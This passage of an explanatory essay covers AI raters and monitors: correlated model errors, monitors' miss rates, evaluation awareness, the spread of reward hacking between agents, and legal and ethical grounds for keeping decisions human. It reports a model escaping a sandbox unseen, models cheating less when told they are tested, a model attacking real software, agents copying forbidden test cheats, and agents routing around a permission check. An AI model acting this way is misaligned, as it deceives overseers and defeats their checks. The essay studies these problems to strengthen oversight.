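At a correlation of 0.56, nearly eight times as many errors slip past both raters as the six expected by a developer who assumed the mistakes were unrelated. Each rater's accuracy is the same in both cases.

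The same problem limits voting. For *k* raters whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that carry the same information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, no number of raters would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

### How alike models' mistakes are

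*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

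More recent models have not escaped this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Their three most accurate raters, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from different companies. Pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as unrelated mistakes would imply. On 400 comparisons, the panels did as follows:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one rater | Correlation of mistakes | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
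|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three most accurate models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the most independent information but was less accurate than the three strong models, so a developer shouldn't choose raters only because they differ from each other. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the three strong models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time.

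In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and its majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, about as often as its best member. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a reading that all the models share and most people reject counts as a shared mistake, even if it is defensible.

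Models also make the same mistakes in specialist work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Using a different kind of AI does not always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little.

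Shared mistakes distort scores as well as votes. An AI rater without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself and rejects right ones that it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues found that such raters overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. In one case that Goel and colleagues describe, a rater scored a small model from its own family above a larger, more accurate one. It marked 71 per cent of the small model's answers correct and 67 per cent of the larger model's, but on a version of the questions with an answer key, the small model had scored 41 per cent and the larger one 51 per cent.

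### Raters that watch for misconduct

Engineers call an AI rater a *monitor* when it checks an agent's conduct rather than its answers. It reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A monitor's warning can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, according to *Technical primer* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AI therefore usually reads everything and people read what it flags, so people don't see what it misses.

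To estimate how much misconduct an AI monitor misses, someone has to find misconduct without using it. AISI tested one of its monitors on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

The miss rate also depends on the model being watched. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protections, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs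 in which the model refused, and AISI had switched its safeguards off, so the result doesn't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The difference between models is still a good reason to retest a monitor whenever the agent it watches changes.

### When a model suspects a test

凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in another AISI test, the same pre-release model considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its score will be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

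The 96 per cent figure doesn't establish that this happened, because a model can consider the possibility and then do what it would have done anyway. Knowing how often the model considers the same possibility during real work would also help. If that rate were 96 per cent too, the suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real work, so it could hardly make the model behave differently between the two.

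There is some direct evidence that a model can cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment covers only one situation, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is general, a test that the model recognises as a test could understate cheating about fivefold.

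Anthropic's own audit found that in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a developer can't correct a test score without knowing the direction and size of the effect. Other developers face the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near the American level within months.

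Developers can learn more from a test that an AI model fails than from one it passes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

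These tests all examined models doing tasks, not rating other models. But the same models often serve as AI raters, and the comparison used to decide whether they replace people is also a test. A developer can reduce the risk by estimating a rater's accuracy from an audit of a sample of its ordinary ratings, because the sampled ratings look no different from the rest.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

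A rater's mistake can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Passing the test required cheating in a way the instructions forbade.

When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, an automatic checker labelled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted, and agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The checker was a very simple rater with one flaw, and agents seem to have treated its approval as permission. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the approval cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

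Vaid then replaced the checker with an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model that had cheated readily as a worker. Two copies of a model don't necessarily fail together if they have different jobs, and the reviewer's job was probably easier because it had a clear written rule to apply. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it, and in nearly all of those cases the cheat was labeled as rejected by the reviewer. An AI rater's accuracy therefore measures how well it catches misconduct, but not whether the misconduct spreads afterward. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, but Vaid didn't test that.

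The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. The tasks were all programming problems with a single bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents that copied each other were workers rather than raters, so it is still unknown whether AI raters would become more lenient after seeing other raters' lenient verdicts. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible to have them rate separately.

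### Whether people have to stay in the loop

Jain and colleagues at DeepMind argue that people will remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate overall. They work on using AI to help people supervise systems that may surpass them, which Shah and others at the company call *amplified oversight*. People may still know some things that AI doesn't, and a model that learns to exploit the weaknesses of one kind of rater may have more difficulty exploiting both kinds. Human values also change, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation unless someone asks them. A capable AI rater might also sabotage its ratings on purpose. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience guarding against sabotage by people.

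People who are less accurate than the AI rater overall can still reduce the number of wrong labels in the training data if they take over the comparisons that they judge better than the AI, like the sentences that DeepMind's AI was least sure about. If they take over comparisons at random, they add wrong labels. For example, if the AI is right on 92 per cent of comparisons and people on 75 per cent, giving people 1,000 random comparisons will add about 170 wrong labels.

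A less accurate person's usefulness as a second checker depends on how strongly their mistakes correlate with the AI's. Suppose a second model is as accurate as the AI, and its mistakes correlate with the AI's at 0.56. By the earlier formula, a person who is wrong 25 per cent of the time catches more of the AI's errors than that model does if the person's correlation with the AI is below about 0.23. Some people won't meet that condition. Shi and colleagues' figure for people recruited online was 0.41, on a similar scale.

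On familiar questions, a model that has learned from thousands of people may predict the majority's preference better than a single rater does. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A, a randomly chosen rater will pick it only 70 per cent of the time. This weakens the argument from values, in which Jain and colleagues say that people are by definition more accurate about human preferences. The argument is strongest for questions that nobody has yet been asked, because the model can't have this advantage there.

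An AI rater's good record in tests wouldn't rule out sabotage, but even noisy human judgments can help detect it. If the same person and AI judged 300 comparisons separately, and their mistakes were unrelated, they should agree on about 213. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, they would agree on about 150, a drop too large to be chance. If it fell only from 92 to 87 per cent, they would agree on about 206, a difference too small to notice. To catch a decline that small, the developer would need more comparisons, or people with enough time to research each answer.

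## Judgments kept human for reasons other than accuracy

If a model makes fewer errors than people at some kind of decision, and having a person check or advise it makes the results worse, then under the simple rule the model should decide. People may still want to make the decision themselves, for any of four reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

A model can take over the work while a person keeps authority over it, meaning the power to change or cancel the result, but that isn't enough for all four reasons:

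| Reason to keep a decision human | What has to stay with a person |
|---|---|
| It expresses someone's own preferences or values | That person's final choice, though a model can prepare it |
| Somebody has to answer for it to the people it affects | Authority to hear objections and change the result |
| People must be able to change course later | Authority to stop the system and take the work back |
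| The work has value to the person doing it | The work itself |

### Decisions about what someone wants

A person seems to be the obvious one to ask about what they want. Jain and colleagues at DeepMind argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

People are by definition the most reliable judges of their own preferences only if the right answer is whatever they say. They then score 100 per cent, as a senior editor would if graded against her own answer key, and the score doesn't measure how well they know themselves. If the right answer is the choice they will be glad of in a year, they can easily be wrong. A model given records of which coats someone bought, wore and returned might predict better than that person which one they will wear next winter.

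People's reports of their own views also vary. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched people's own answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. People did better than the model, but it dates from 2024, and a model that averaged out these fluctuations could in principle predict someone's next answer better than their last answer does.

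The objection defeats the claim about accuracy, but some choices do more than show what someone prefers. A patient who agrees to an operation gives the surgeon permission. A surgeon who operates because a model puts the probability that she would agree at 99 per cent still operates without her consent. Similarly, predicting how someone would vote doesn't cast their vote.

This reason applies if the person would still have to make the choice even when the prediction was certain to be right. People would still have to decide whether to have an operation, but they wouldn't have to choose the next song on a playlist.

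This reason also applies only to the person whose preference it is. When a patient is unconscious, relatives often have to say what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of such predictions and found that relatives and other stand-ins were right 68 per cent of the time. Stand-ins aren't right by definition, so they would have good reason to consult a model that predicted better.

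### Decisions that somebody has to answer for

Someone refused a bank loan can ask why, point out a mistake and demand a correction. A model can produce an explanation for the refusal, but nobody can sue it, dismiss it or vote it out of office. One argument for leaving such decisions to people is that applicants are entitled to an answer about their own case from someone who has something to lose by getting it wrong, even if the model's average error rate is low.

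The strongest objection to keeping these judgments human is that the people affected also want fewer mistakes. In one of the New York bail simulations by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, the algorithm jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Many defendants would presumably rather be released by an algorithm than jailed by a judge who can explain the decision.

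This objection is convincing about who should make the first decision, but less so about who should hear complaints. A bank could let a model assess every application and give a named employee power to reopen any refusal. That employee doesn't have to assess applications more accurately than the model, because the applicant may bring new information, such as proof that a debt on file belongs to someone else.

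The reason applies when a decision imposes a serious loss on a particular person who might know something that would change the decision. This includes refusing a loan but not converting miles to kilometres.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

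Organisations can't avoid the article by adding a token reviewer. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

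Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, Article 14 doesn't require a person to make or approve each decision, as long as people keep the authority to overrule the system.

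These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many in hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the first date is 16 months later than planned and that the oversight duties haven't changed. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one of those for high-risk systems had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the EU has only gained time.

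### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Requiring human oversight by law doesn't make it effective. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some stressed that staff could ignore the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input.

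According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask, because they often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Green also argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency can reassure the public that a person has the final word, and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong, so nobody has to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

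An invented example shows how oversight could correct some errors and still do harm. A welfare office considers software that flags 1,000 people for fraud each year, 200 of them wrongly. The office would reject the software if it worked alone, but buys it because caseworkers will review every flag. They catch 50 of the mistakes, and the other 150 people wrongly lose their benefits. Review prevents a quarter of the errors, but without the promise of review the office would not have bought the software, and those 150 people would not have lost their benefits because of it.

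Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

One reply is that people do badly at oversight specifically when they see the machine's advice on every case. They did better in the DeepMind study, where they judged only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was low. This is a good argument for testing other arrangements, and Green's proposal would allow such tests.

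Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers can be effective if they have enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can check the first two before it buys a system. But Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do and contain little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

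Oversight can also serve purposes other than catching errors. An employee who hears appeals gives applicants someone to argue with, and can correct mistakes that applicants point out but the employee would never have spotted alone. Green's first step is therefore a weaker objection to appeals than to routine review. The second step applies to both, because an agency could use a good appeals process to excuse a bad algorithm. How often agencies do this is hard to measure, since nobody can observe what they would have bought without the policy.

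### Keeping the power to change course

A model's lower error rate is a reason to let it decide today's cases, but not to give up the ability to return those decisions to people. The model may get worse after an update, receive cases unlike those in the test, or turn out to pursue something nobody intended. If people can still change the allocation, they can correct a bad one.

Microsoft AI applies this idea to its own models in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released in September 2026. The code aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must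 accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls the code a constitution of sorts for future models.

When a person interrupts a model that is probably right, the model should carry on under the rule of comparative reliability but stop under the code.

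Article 14 requires companies to give people the means to stop a system, while the code asks the model to accept being stopped. Both are needed, because a stop button is of little use if an agent gets the same result by another route, as some coding agents did when a permission check blocked them, and a model that accepts shutdown still needs someone with the authority and knowledge to order one. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

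The main objection is that people will often use their power badly, and more often as models improve. In the earlier example of an editor reviewing a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, only 31 per cent of the editor's objections were correct. Stopping a task partway can also do harm, for instance by leaving a server half patched. Some decisions are too fast for anyone to interrupt, like those of the system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

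These are good reasons not to have people intervene in every case, but people can still control the arrangement. An air force, for example, can change or remove its crash-avoidance system between flights, even though pilots don't have to approve each manoeuvre.

This reason for keeping a decision human applies when people couldn't take the decision back after handing it over. Taking it back requires a way to stop the system without its cooperation and someone else ready to do the work. Irreversible harm isn't enough by itself, because a printed libel does the same damage whether an editor or an AI model approved it. The reason applies if a publisher has let its last editors go, or if the model can change its own permissions. The publisher can check by switching the model off for a day and seeing whether the work continues.

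### Work that people want to do

Some people want to keep a task because they enjoy it or because it is part of who they are. An editor who loves tracing a disputed border through old treaties loses that pleasure when a model does it in ten seconds. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who asked in 1973 whether there should be a "deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" to make work rewarding.

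In July 2026, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, reported where 448 software developers at Microsoft would draw the line. The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then classified the most autonomy each developer would accept for each task, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with them. The 1,535 answers divided like this:

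| Most autonomy the developer would accept | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| AI does nothing, makes suggestions, or produces work that a developer must approve | 74% |
| AI decides and acts, but the developer can veto | 10% |
| AI decides and acts alone | 16% |

For coding, testing and infrastructure, AI was typically limited to work that a developer must approve. For design, planning, communication and mentoring, it was typically limited to suggestions.

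Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, with 18 per cent lower odds for each standard deviation increase in accountability. Those who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI decide without their approval (22 per cent lower odds), while those under heavier demands were more willing (20 per cent higher). How important developers considered a task made no clear difference. If a company lets its developers divide work between themselves and AI, they may therefore protect the tasks they feel attached to rather than the ones that matter most to the project.

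These effects are modest. Everything the researchers measured explained 7 per cent of the variation in the limits, and other differences between developers explained about another 42 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the developers they contacted responded, and they excluded 412 people who wrote too little, so the sample probably over-represents developers with strong views. The study also can't separate enjoyment of the work from doubts about the AI's accuracy, because nobody told the developers how good the AI was. Someone who refuses to let AI design a system may expect it to do a bad job.

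Collins and colleagues avoided that problem in a study from November 2026. They had 800 Americans act as a manager and decide whether to assign each of 63 projects to a person or an AI. Participants saw how much more or less accurate the person would be than the AI, and how much the person would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. For 600 of the participants, each project was also labeled low, medium or high stakes.

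The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to accuracy and to enjoyment, and divided the first by the second. The result is an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy. In the group of 200 that saw no stakes, it was about 3.5. The last column below applies the other rates to the publisher's claims about geography, where the editor gets 90 per cent right and the model 94:

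| Stakes | Enjoyment points per point of accuracy | Enjoyment that would offset the editor's 4-point deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 12 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 16 |
| High | 6.11 | 24 |

In the group without stakes, people also cared more about sparing someone a task they would dislike (3.0 points) than about giving them one they would like (4.1).

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, whose answers depended much more on the stakes than people's did. For low-stakes projects, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. For high-stakes projects, five models never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. A model assigning a company's work would therefore probably balance accuracy and enjoyment differently than the company's managers would.

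The participants weren't real managers, and no customer suffered from their choices. The exchange rate also depends on the scale, and nobody knows how much pleasure 12 points represent. The study is good evidence that many people consider enjoyment a legitimate reason to accept worse results, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

The strongest objection to leaving a judgment with people because they enjoy making it is that others suffer from their mistakes. An editor's pleasure in the work doesn't help a reader who relies on a wrong date. A fair test is whether the people who would bear the extra errors would accept them if they knew how many there would be. A hobbyist who makes maps for personal use easily passes this test. Readers of a quiz book might accept four more errors per 100 sentences, but patients would be unlikely to accept more missed cancers to make a radiologist's work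 more interesting.

### When a signature is empty

An organisation can give all the work to a model and still have a person sign the result. The signature is meaningless if the result would have been the same whatever the signer found or thought. Choudhuri and colleagues describe one way this happens, the "hollow orchestrator". The person keeps their job title but can no longer follow what they approve, and their veto exists in name only.

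A careful reviewer of an excellent model would approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is signing without checking. The errors that the publisher plants to test its editors are better evidence. An editor who catches half of them has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing ten in a row. A bank can similarly test its appeals by submitting a case with new evidence that should reverse the decision.

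A reviewer's authority also depends on what happens when they say no. If the system goes ahead anyway after a deadline, or if refusing takes a manager's permission and approving doesn't, the reviewer has little authority however carefully they read. For an editor who valued doing the research, signing off is no substitute, even with full authority.

Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that developers be accountable for how they reviewed the work as well as for the finished product. The publisher could apply this by having editors record which source they checked before signing a sentence. It would then have to give editors the five minutes it takes to check each sentence, or remove their names from the sentences they had no time to check.
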